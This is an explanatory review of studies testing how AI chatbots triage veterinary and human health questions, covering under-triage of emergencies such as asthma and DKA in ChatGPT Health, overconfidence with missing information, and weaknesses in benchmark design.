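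In one case from the benchmark, an owner had put a nappy on a dog that seemed to be in heat and posted a photo of the stain. The vet thought it was very likely pyometra, an infection of the womb that can kill a dog within days. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, classified the stain as normal bleeding from the heat cycle and recommended a vet only if the bleeding became excessive or other symptoms appeared. When the researchers gave the model passages from a veterinary textbook, its answer mentioned pyometra as a possibility and recommended an examination.

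In another case, retrieval made the diagnosis worse but not the triage. The same model's first answer correctly included a skin tumour as a possible cause of a lump on a Chihuahua's neck. After the model received a passage about cysts in the throat and neck, its answer changed to a possible salivary gland cyst. Both answers included advice to see a vet.

### Owners as judges of the answer

An owner who asks a chatbot, like the helpfulness judge, reads the answer without a vet's answer to compare it with. In *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions*, Griot and Ward (2026) took two questions from a Reddit forum and had GPT-4o and a vet with 25 years of experience each write 150 to 250 words in reply. 201 people rated the replies without knowing which were the vet's.

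The readers preferred ChatGPT's reply 68% of the time. They trusted its replies 88% of the time and the vet's 80%. The biggest difference was in empathy, where ChatGPT averaged 4.53 out of 5 and the vet 3.35.

Griot and Ward didn't assess whether the replies were accurate, and two questions and one vet provide little support for any general claim. ChatGPT may have deserved its ratings. Members of the public rated the quality of its replies higher than vets and vet students did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on the vet's replies. The trained readers may have noticed flaws in ChatGPT's replies that the public missed. Or they may have disliked the less precise terminology that Griot and Ward mention, which might not have affected the animal's care.

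In the same survey, 94% said they would not trust an AI to produce a diagnosis and treatment plan without a vet, so people who know they are talking to a chatbot may be warier than the 88% suggests. But people's general opinions of AI may not predict how they act when a chatbot gives them a clear, kind answer late at night.

### Tests of urgency advice

PetQA has no labels for urgency, so it can't be used to measure the rate of under-triage. Its builders also removed answers as uninformative if they only recommended going to a clinic. That makes sense for a test of knowledge, but it may have removed some of the most urgent cases.

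Chawla, Alsadoon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Based Veterinary Symptom-Assessment Chatbots*, directly tested how a chatbot judges urgency. They wrote 13 cases in the words an owner might use and had two experts agree on the diagnosis and level of care for each. They then typed each case once into PetAiVet, a public chatbot for pet owners, gave it no further information, and compared its reply with the experts' answer.

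Four of the 13 replies fully matched the experts' answer. In most of the others, the chatbot recognised the general problem but was vague about the diagnosis or the next step.

Four of the cases were emergencies, and PetAiVet handled one of them well. In that case, a male cat kept going to the litter tray, passed only a few drops of urine and was crying. The chatbot identified a probable urinary tract blockage, classed the case as critical and warned that the cat could die within 24 to 48 hours without treatment.

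The chatbot did worse with a dog that was breathing heavily, had briefly collapsed and did not want to move. The experts considered this a heart emergency, but the chatbot underestimated the urgency. In the remaining two cases, an animal struggling to breathe and one that had eaten chocolate, it identified the problem but did not make clear how fast the owner should act. Such a reply would count as "acceptable" on the study's scoring scale, but the chocolate reply is rated high risk in the results table. High risk seems right to me, because a vet can make a dog vomit up chocolate, but this works best in the first few hours.

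With only one good reply in four emergencies, the study is too small to estimate how often the chatbot handles emergencies well. The study ran each case once, and the company doesn't disclose which model PetAiVet uses. The paper is also inconsistent. Its text reports some over-triage, but its table lists none, and the expected advice for one stomach illness is a vet visit in one table and monitoring in another.

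General chatbots have tended instead to overestimate urgency. *Horse Diagnosis and Triage Accuracy of GPT-4o*, an early study, gave the model ten written cases and compared its assessments with those of a specialist horse vet. Its most probable diagnosis was quite accurate in most cases, and it sometimes rated the urgency higher than necessary. Even if it never under-triaged in those ten cases, its true rate of under-triage could be as high as about one in four.

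The most substantial triage study of dogs, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Models for Veterinary Triage* (Wong, Slapeta and Livingstone, 2024), used records from the emergency department of a university animal hospital in Sydney, with a planned sample of 340 cases. Three vets, two nurses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 assigned each dog a waiting time, from none to four hours. The study used the vets' median as the benchmark. By that measure, ChatGPT caught around 80% to 90% of critical cases, but it also rated around 60% of the non-urgent dogs as needing a vet immediately.

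In an app for owners, those rates would lead to many unnecessary urgent vet visits. If 10 of 100 owners had a critically ill dog and the other 90 had a dog that could wait, a tool that caught nine of the 10 and wrongly flagged 60% of the rest would send 63 owners to a vet immediately, and only one in seven of them would need to go that urgently. The real figures could be better or worse, because ChatGPT was given each dog's heart rate, breathing rate and gum colour, which few owners could supply. The vets also didn't fully agree with each other.

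Wong and colleagues also tested ChatGPT as a check on nurses. The nurses alone identified 87% of critical cases, and adding ChatGPT's flags raised this to 95%. The increase would benefit the dogs concerned, but ChatGPT flagged only about 62% of the critical cases that the nurses missed (8 of every 13), which is about the same as the share of non-urgent dogs it flagged. Its flags may therefore have carried little information about the cases where the nurses needed help. The researchers combined the ratings afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether a busy nurse would act on flags that are so often false.

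In an older and smaller test, *Can ChatGPT Diagnose my Collapsing Dog?*, Abani, De Decker and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the histories of 20 dogs that had fits, fainting spells or similar episodes. It diagnosed 11 correctly. It recognised all five dogs whose epilepsy came from a visible problem in the brain, four of the five that fainted, two of the five with epilepsy of no known cause, and none of the five with a disorder that causes bouts of involuntary movement.

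### Poisons, drug doses and harm

The chocolate case is the only test of poisoning advice in these studies, and none of them tests drug doses for pets separately. PetQA includes 377 questions about treatment, but its factuality score gives every fact the same weight. If a chatbot stated nine correct facts about a cat's sore leg and then recommended paracetamol, which can kill a cat, its precision would only drop from 100% to 90%. A useful test of dosing advice would count dangerous recommendations separately.

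There also appears to be no published case that traces an animal's injury or death to a chatbot's advice, though vets have warned that it could happen. Mitrofanov (2026), in *ИИ вместо врача* ("AI instead of a doctor"), reports that Anatoly Isaykin, the chief vet of a clinic in Yekaterinburg, said that diagnosing and treating pets with AI could kill them. The report doesn't describe a particular animal.

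The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, since such harm would be hard to detect. If a chatbot tells an owner to wait and the dog dies overnight, the owner may never mention the chat, and the vet has no particular reason to ask. Polapragada mentions a US database with 1.28 million reports of adverse drug events in animals, but nothing similar seems to exist for chatbot advice. Vets meet owners who arrive with a diagnosis from AI, and the British Veterinary Association's *Artificial Intelligence* announces a toolkit partly meant to help with this. But vets don't see the owners who stay home because a chatbot wrongly reassured them.

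### Vet-AI's test of its own model

Some companies offer owners a chatbot along with access to vets. Joii Pet Care, an app from the British company Vet-AI, combines automated triage with video consultations. VetClick's *Vet-AI's Proprietary LLM Outperforms Gemini And ChatGPT In Independent Veterinary Benchmarking* describes an AI "receptionist" that does the first triage and specialist agents that deal with common conditions. The company hasn't published how often the receptionist sends a case to the wrong agent.

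In April 2025, three UK vets compared Vet-AI's model with Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT 4.0, without knowing which model had produced which reply. The enquiries were simulated. The trade site VetSurgeon gives the results:

| Model | Clinical accuracy | Stopped triage at the right point |
|---|---|---|
| Vet-AI | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 69% | 75% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 50% | 56% |

These are the company's own results. In its announcement, the company calls the benchmarking independent but doesn't name an outside body that ran it. It also advertises accuracy in "real-world veterinary triage", although no real owners took part.

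Each model may also have been tested on only 16 enquiries rather than 48. VetSurgeon reports responses to 48 simulated enquiries, which suggests that each model answered all 48, but VetClick describes 48 conversations generated by the three models, which could mean 16 each. The percentages fit 16 each, since the accuracy figures correspond to 13, 11 and 8 out of 16, and the figures for stopping to 13, 12 and 9. If each model had answered 48 enquiries, all six results would be unlikely to be whole sixteenths. With 16 each, Vet-AI's model was accurate in two more conversations than Gemini, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%.

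The result could still be real, because Vet-AI says it trained the model on more than 400,000 video consultations, and a model with that much relevant data might well beat a general chatbot from early 2025. An accuracy of 81% would also be far above the 19% to 37.9% that Polapragada reports for diagnoses by symptom checkers made for lay users, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The model got something wrong in about a fifth of cases, and the company doesn't report how often that meant telling the owner of a seriously ill animal to wait, which is what an owner would most want to know.

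### The vets behind the apps

Vet-AI says its veterinary teams review every case each week. It also says the model handles more than 12,000 interactions a month, or roughly 2,800 a week. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take over 90 hours a week. A company that employs vets could manage this, but reviewers start to skim when work is this repetitive.

A bigger problem is that the weekly review comes too late for emergencies. A cat with a blocked bladder can die in a day or two, and the review may be six days away. In the formula from the first section, reviewing every case makes r equal to 1, but c is close to zero for an emergency. The review can improve the model for later animals, which is the main purpose Vet-AI gives for it.

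Owners who go on to book a video consultation get a much better check of the chatbot's advice, because the vet receives a summary of the chat beforehand and can question the owner and look at the animal. But an owner whom the chatbot has reassured has less reason to book, so the consultation is least likely to catch the most serious error, which is reassuring the owner of an animal that needs care.

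According to IBTimes UK's *This Founder Is Working To Make AI Safer for Pet Owners*, the free chatbot from Dial A Vet, a telehealth company, identifies "red-alert situations" and escalates them to licensed vets when necessary, and vets review "high-priority interactions". The article is promotional and gives no figures for how many chats the vets see, how quickly they see them or what they change.

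This could work faster than a weekly review, but it depends on the chatbot recognising the emergency. If Dial A Vet's chatbot made the mistake that PetAiVet made with the collapsed dog, the chat might not count as high-priority and no vet would read it. Vets could find out how often this happens by reading a random sample of the chats rated low-priority and following up the animals. Vet-AI's weekly reviews should already contain similar information. Neither company appears to have published data on the errors its vets catch or miss.

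## How vague or incomplete wording changes the answer

Pet owners and people asking about their own health describe the problem to a chatbot in a few lines. A message such as "Bad stomach pain since last night, what could it be?" leaves out the person's age, whether they have a fever and whether they could be pregnant. Wording can affect the answer in two ways. A model may answer differently when the same facts are phrased differently, a fault that a better model could fix. The message may also lack a fact that decides the answer, in which case even a perfect model has to ask for it or guess.

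### The same symptoms in different words

Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, studied the effect of phrasing using real messages patients had sent to doctors on a consultation website. A language model screened 20,000 messages and kept the 2,697 (about 13%) that explicitly asked for a diagnosis or a cause, in words such as "what could this be". It rejected messages that only asked what to do, how to treat something or whether it was serious, along with any it was unsure about.

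The filter would have excluded the pig keeper's question about an injection for bloody stool, and "is this serious?" is the central question in triage. The results therefore apply to people who already know they want a diagnosis.

The researchers labelled seven features of each message:

- a guess at the diagnosis
- irrelevant personal details
- no measurements or test results
- no account of when the symptoms began or how they developed
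- several requests mixed together, or a muddled question
- fear or panic
- the first person, which almost every message used.

A model then rewrote each message as a short third-person case summary, removing the emotion, irrelevant details and extra requests but keeping the medical facts. It could not fill in missing measurements or history. Every rewrite ended with "What is the most likely diagnosis?"

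Five models answered both versions. To score the answers, three stronger models listed the most likely conditions for each case and the dangerous ones that a doctor would want to rule out. A condition counted if at least two of the three listed it. The table gives the results for the original messages, then for the rewrites. The last row gives the scores for the doctors' original replies on the website.

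| | Likely conditions named | Dangerous conditions named | Conditions per answer | Answers that admit uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 4.5 → 3.8 | 63.9% → 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 7.5 → 3.4 | 94.6% → 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 4.6 → 3.6 | 59.2% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 4.6 → 3.5 | 67.7% → 14.7% |
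| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 4.7 → 3.6 | 68.3% → 22.8% |
| Doctors | 41.3% | 16.7% | 2.2 | 45.3% |

After the rewrite, the models listed fewer conditions, and a slightly larger share of those were plausible, but they left out more of the dangerous ones. They also mostly stopped saying that they needed more information, although they had the same medical facts as before, perhaps because a tidy summary looks like an exam question, which always has an answer.

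The change of question may explain much of this, because "What could this be?" tends to prompt a list and "What is the most likely diagnosis?" a single answer. When Li and colleagues neutralised only the content features, the answers barely changed. Neutralising the tone or the format, which includes the question itself, had a larger effect. The study therefore doesn't show whether a calm patient gets a worse answer than a frightened one. Rewrites that kept each patient's own question would test that better.

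A smaller experiment on exam questions changed one feature at a time. GPT-4.1-mini answered 59.9% of the unaltered questions correctly. Adding a line about the patient's anxiety lowered accuracy only to 58.7%, and rewriting the case in the first person lowered it to 59.6%. Adding a user's belief that contradicted the model's answer lowered it much further, to 49.2%, and removing the patient's history lowered it to 38.0%.

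The doctors wrote short replies that named only the few conditions they thought most likely, whereas models wrote the reference lists and tend to write long ones. The doctors' low scores therefore don't show that they missed more emergencies than the models did. Two clinicians also checked 50 of the reference lists and agreed that ten omitted a dangerous condition.

The obvious remedy is to tell a model to include dangerous conditions. This worked, but GPT-4.1-mini's average list for the rewritten messages grew from 3.8 conditions to 8.4, which is little help to someone deciding whether to go to hospital. A question back to the patient might have narrowed the list, but the test allowed only one reply, so a model got no credit for asking. (A test of ChatGPT Health, covered in the next section, banned clarifying questions outright.)

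### One missing fact

A clearly worded health question can still leave out facts that change the answer. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "What should I take for a headache?" The right answer differs for someone who is pregnant, takes a blood thinner or has liver disease. Rephrasing the question or searching the medical literature can't supply the missing fact, because only the patient has it.

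Pregnancy can change the urgency as well as the choice of drug. Suppose a 31-year-old woman writes that she has had a bad headache since the morning. If she isn't pregnant and has no warning signs, she can take a painkiller and see whether it passes. If she is 34 weeks pregnant, the headache may be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a high blood pressure disorder that can lead to seizures, and someone needs to check her blood pressure that day. A tool that only checked whether a drug was safe could still under-triage her by answering "take paracetamol and rest", because paracetamol is the usual painkiller in pregnancy.

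When does a tool know enough to answer? Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, give an exact definition: the facts are sufficient when nothing still missing could change the decision. They apply it to medical scoring systems, where a total at or above a threshold θ means high risk. Fill in the missing items with their lowest possible points to get S_min, and with their highest to get S_max. The case is decided if

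S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ

One of these systems, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure is therefore at high risk regardless of the other three items. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anywhere from 1 to 4. If the patient then says they have never had a stroke or mini-stroke, the score must be 1 or 2, and the risk category depends only on whether they are 75 or over.

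One patient can give more facts than another and still be further from a decision, and models are prone to miss this. Watanabe and colleagues showed models pairs of cases in which the facts settled the decision in one case but not the other, and asked which was which. Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning at length, chose wrongly in 12.5% of pairs. When the researchers added another relevant fact that still left the undecided case undecided, the error rate rose to 23.3%. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 34.2% to 52.5% without reasoning. With maximum reasoning, it rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, or from two errors to six in 120 pairs, which could be chance.

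The models seem to treat the number of relevant facts as a sign that they have enough information. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because irrelevant text had the opposite effect when the models answered without reasoning. A long, careful message that omits a pregnancy may therefore be riskier than a vague one.

Simple software can do the arithmetic instead. *Grading the Graders* describes a checking rule, based on the Alvarado score for appendicitis, that gives a range of possible scores when some inputs are missing. But most messages to a chatbot don't correspond to any scoring system.

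### A program that chooses the questions

Abbasian and colleagues built a more general tool that sits between the user and the chatbot. GPT-5.5 extracts the symptoms from the user's message. The tool then looks them up in a database that links symptoms to diagnoses, retrieves up to eight candidates, and weights them equally. It then chooses the yes-or-no question that should reduce its uncertainty the most.

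It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for n equally weighted diagnoses is log₂ n bits. Eight candidates give 3 bits. Suppose four of the eight cause a fever. Either answer to a question about fever leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. Suppose only one of the eight causes a stiff neck. A "yes" would settle the diagnosis, but seven times in eight the answer is "no" and leaves seven candidates. The expected uncertainty afterwards is

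7/8 × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.46 bits

so this question gains only 0.54 bits, and the tool asks about fever first.

After each reply, the tool rules out the diagnoses that don't fit. Once only one is left, it passes that diagnosis to the chatbot. If it runs out of useful questions, or has asked five, it looks for a family of related conditions that covers at least half of the original candidates. If there isn't one, it abstains.

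This is a sensible way to reach a diagnosis in few questions, but it isn't designed for triage. The stiff neck might point to meningitis, which is a good reason to ask about it first, but the entropy rule doesn't consider how dangerous a condition is. The method can also wrongly rule out a diagnosis when a symptom is absent. If the database links heart attacks to chest pain, the method rules out a heart attack for any patient who reports no chest pain, although some heart attacks cause none. The database has 129,815 diagnoses but only 82,813 links to symptoms, so at least 47,000 diagnoses have no linked symptom and can never become candidates.

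The researchers tested the tool on 1,034 computer-generated cases with about half of the symptoms hidden. A simulated patient answered the tool's questions from the full record. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, put the exact diagnosis first in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases when they answered directly or after rephrasing the message, and in 57.7% to 71.1% when they used the tool's questions.

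That gain is inflated. An answer counted as exact only if it matched the record's wording, and the tool gave the models candidate names to choose from, while models without the tool had to produce the exact name themselves. Always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, well above any of the models without the tool, and the tool's instructions were to prefer viral to bacterial sinusitis when several candidates remained, unless certain signs were present. Scoring by broad disease category is fairer. On that measure, the average share of correct first answers still rose from 79.1% to 89.5%, cutting errors by about half.

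The tool abstained on 35 cases, or 3.4%. Abbasian and colleagues didn't compare it with a chatbot that asks its own questions, so the test shows that the extra facts help, but not that this method is the best way to find them.

A second test asked whether a given food was safe for a patient with an undisclosed condition. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly called 6 of 186 unsafe foods safe with the tool and 42 without it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the tool, making 26 such errors instead of 5. These figures are weak evidence about whether asking questions helps, because the paper's methods section states that the models without the tool had the patient's condition in the prompt. The results section describes the condition as withheld. The tool needed six questions on average, and as many as eleven, to find out about the condition. One open question about illnesses, allergies and pregnancy might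 have been enough.

Unlike real people, the simulated patient also never misunderstood a question or forgot a symptom. In a trial covered later, participants gave chatbots only part of the relevant information.

### How well models take a history

Seo, Kim and colleagues let models choose their own questions in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026). Clinicians listed the facts that guidelines call for in 26 diseases. Each model then interviewed 520 simulated patients, starting with only their main complaint and basic details such as age and sex. In five questions, GPT-4.1 gathered an average of 4.82 facts that matched the guideline, compared with 4.35 for human clinicians and between 3.74 and 4.19 for four small open models. A separate model diagnosed the patients from the transcripts and was right 74.6% of the time with GPT-4.1's interviews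 and 68.2% with the clinicians'.

The models in this study are old, and current ones may well do better. But the scoring may have favoured the models over the clinicians. Every question came with a list of options, and each option the patient didn't choose also counted as a fact, since the absence of a symptom is informative. An interviewer who offered longer lists could therefore score more points per question. The study also left out rare diseases and any that need an examination or scan, and it did not score urgency.

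Longer interviews, of up to nine questions, gathered more facts but did not produce better diagnoses. Seo and colleagues suggest that a model may focus on a loosely related keyword and keep asking about it. Versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 asked about a wider range of symptoms and gathered more guideline facts in Korean, but made more correct diagnoses in English, where they asked about one symptom at a time.

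Models also tend to stop asking questions too soon. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with a known number of missing facts. When a logic problem lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Asking questions in the wrong order also lowered accuracy when one answer determined which question should come next, as in a guideline's decision tree, even if the model eventually obtained every fact.

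### What a question costs

A clarifying question takes time, and some users will leave without answering it. Asking is worthwhile if

p × L > D + q × M

where p is the chance that the answer changes the advice, L is the harm this would prevent, D is the harm from the delay, q is the chance that the user gives up, and M is the harm if they do. Someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance whatever their age, so p is close to zero and the tool should not ask. With the headache, p is small but L is large.

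Suppose 1,000 women ask a tool about a headache and 20 of them are in late pregnancy (all numbers here are invented). A tool that answers without asking anything gives those 20 the wrong advice. If 5% of users leave at each question, a tool that asks only about pregnancy loses one of the 20 and advises the other 19 correctly. If it asks six questions, about 74% of users (0.95⁶) stay to the end, so about five of the 20 and 260 of the others leave without advice. The tool should ask about pregnancy first and have a good reason for each question after that.

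The value of q is unknown, as there seem to be no published figures on how many people abandon a health chatbot because of its questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports some reassuring evidence from four studies with 163 people in total. Participants valued being asked for details even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomized, blinded comparison, they also rated a chatbot designed to ask for context as more helpful than a standard one. But study volunteers are probably more patient than someone seeking help for pain at night.

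A tool can sometimes give conditional advice without first asking a follow-up question, such as "Take paracetamol, but if you are more than 20 weeks pregnant, call your maternity unit now." The user doesn't have to wait, and still has the warning if they leave after one message. This works for one or two conditions. With ten, few people would read to the end, and the user has to work out which one applies.

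### Guessing, and how sure the guess sounds

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether 2026 models notice missing information by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A good reply would point out the gap, express doubt or ask a question. AI judges from rival companies assessed how often each model gave a confident answer instead. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, its rate fell to 14%.

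Doctors were mostly stricter than the AI judges. Two independent doctors rated a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One rated 48% of the replies overconfident and the other 30%, while the four AI judges rated between 16% and 34% of the same replies overconfident.

The deletions were rough, which could bias the results either way. Afrasyab checked the 33 different prompts behind that sample and found that 14 were still answerable after the cut, so a confident reply to those may have been fine. But 24 of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, which made it obvious that text was missing. A message from a woman who doesn't mention her pregnancy looks complete, so in real use models may more often answer without the information they need.

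The models also guessed on exam questions. Afrasyab removed the patient description from the questions, added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question" and told the models that such an option might be correct. They still picked a medical answer 10% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, the most cautious model in conversation, did so most often, but with only 100 questions per model, the differences could be due to chance.

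A model's stated confidence may not drop much when it is guessing. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a model that had to tell Alzheimer-type decline from depression. In most conditions it was always right and stated a modest 75% to 85% confidence. With moderate decline and conflicting information, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its confidence still averaged 73%, with an average of 70% on wrong answers and 76% on right ones. Nine trials are very few, but a gap that small would make it hard to set a confidence threshold for escalating cases.

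Another way to gauge certainty is to ask a model the same question many times and see whether its answers agree. Abbasian and colleagues did this 500 times with a case of viral sore throat in which some symptoms were hidden. Without the clarifying questions, several of the models answered "acute tonsillitis" every time. The error came from the missing symptoms, so repeating the question could not expose it. A tool that referred cases to a person only when its answers disagreed would not have referred this one.

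## ChatGPT Health and the test of its emergency advice

Many wrong answers from chatbots are due to missing facts, but a chatbot can also give the wrong advice when it has the decisive fact. The best-known example is ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes is to recommend how urgently a user should follow up with a clinician. No professional checks its answers before the user sees them, so only the user can notice an error.

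Two days after the launch, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing the tool's triage recommendations. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The press repeated the figure, and other researchers soon disputed it.

### 960 answers from 30 scenarios

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine and made two versions of each. One gave only the symptoms and history. The other added findings such as laboratory results, pulse and oxygen level. Each of these 60 vignettes then went to the tool in 16 variants, because the team switched four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether family or friends had played the symptoms down, and whether something like insurance or transport stood in the way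 of care. Each of the 960 messages started a new conversation and asked for one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now.

Three doctors set the right answers from clinical guidelines. They gave half of the vignettes a single letter and the other half two neighbouring letters, either of which was acceptable. The headline results come from the single-letter half:

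| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B (weeks) | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D (emergency) | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The tool over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting an ordinary appointment, and it sent none of those patients to an emergency room. Some of these errors look reasonable. When a 24-year-old man with a sore throat and a slight fever reported a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, the tool told him to stay at home in all 16 variants. Without those results, it told him to see a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16 variants, because someone should check for strep. The doctors' answer was "monitor at home" for both versions, but a patient who hasn't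 been tested can't know that the result would be negative.

The tool also under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, which is harder to excuse. These errors came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who are short of insulin. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, the tool under-triaged the asthma attack in 13 of 16 responses with findings and 15 of 16 without, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. It under-triaged DKA in 5 of 16 responses with findings and none without. In a later round, the team tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool triaged them correctly in all 128 responses.

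### Naming the warning sign and explaining it away

In the asthma scenario, a 36-year-old man has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. He can breathe out at only 62% of his best speed, and the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly high. The carbon dioxide is the most worrying sign because people breathing hard in an asthma attack usually breathe out more of it than normal, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring.

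ChatGPT Health identified this. One explanation called the level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was still speaking in full sentences. Its triage answer was C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Much the same happened with DKA. The tool correctly diagnosed an "early or mild" case, but treated normal potassium, normal kidney function and the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring. DKA is an emergency even when mild. The normal laboratory values may have led the tool to under-triage the case, since it never did so when they were left out. In the peer review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the researchers suggest that the model did not recommend emergency care until the emergency was undeniable.

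The mistake is to let the absence of a late sign cancel the presence of an early one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of patients whose asthma attack will turn critical have raised carbon dioxide, compared with 3% of the others. Suppose also that 60% of the first group can still speak in full sentences, compared with 95% of the second. Raised carbon dioxide then multiplies the odds of a critical attack by 10, and speaking in full sentences multiplies them by 0.63. If the two signs are independent within each group, the odds for a patient with both are still 6.3 times what they were, and the patient should go to hospital.

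An answer like this may well reassure a user more than one that missed the sign, because it looks as if someone has weighed the evidence. The tool's stated confidence would not have warned anyone either, since it averaged 79% on correct answers and 76% on wrong ones, and within a given vignette it did not predict which answers were right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time.

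The same pattern has appeared in a newer model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old with diabetes, a low fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. This could be Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly and needs surgery. Claude Opus 4.8 attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes and advised a routine visit "today or tomorrow". It advised going to the emergency room only for a temperature above 38.5°C, spreading swelling or substantial pain. Two urologists judged that this advice could falsely reassure the patient and delay the operation.

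### Reassuring relatives and an erratic banner

A remark that family or friends thought it was nothing serious made no significant difference when the doctors had settled on a single right letter. In the borderline half, the tool changed its letter in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Medical Brief overstated this by reporting that the platform was nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. The study's 11.7 is an odds ratio for any change of letter, up or down, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. The rate of changes was four times as high with such a remark, and 30 of the 32 changes that followed one stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

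Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. The under-triage rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

ChatGPT Health can show suicidal patients a "Help is available" banner that links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, but it did so inconsistently. The team tested seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts, again with two versions of each and 16 variants of each version. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses and never appeared in four of the seven scenarios. For a 27-year-old who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no laboratory results and in none when it contained normal ones, although a normal blood count does not indicate a patient's risk of suicide. For a patient whose antidepressants had failed,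 it appeared in all 16 responses with results and in 7 of 16 without them.

The counts reported by Ramaswamy and colleagues only weakly support their claim that the pattern is inverted, with the banner more likely to appear for patients at lower risk. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the supplement lists a method and in 23 of 96 where it lists active suicidal thoughts without a method, and all 23 came from the antidepressant scenario. "Erratic" describes the pattern better. That is still a serious problem, because OpenAI estimates that over a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Medical Economics.

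Other chatbots also give incomplete responses to crises. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

### The same cases without the letters

Few people would write to a chatbot in the format this test used. The prompt required the tool to use only the information given, pick one letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions, keep its explanation under 150 words and add a confidence percentage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that any of these instructions could change the result, and they ran two studies to test this.

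For the first, they had language models write 17 new scenarios under a doctor's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when the message read like a patient's and the model could answer freely. The most striking result came from the asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format, with identical content. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency room, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. When they could answer freely, all three recommended emergency care every time. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

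An early version of the paper contained only this study, and its title attributed triage failure to format, not model capability. The researchers narrowed that claim because of the second study, which tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, in the plain variant without relatives or obstacles. A doctor checked the patient-style rewrites for accuracy, and two language models converted the free-text answers into letters. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes that the 52% figure is based on.

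| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

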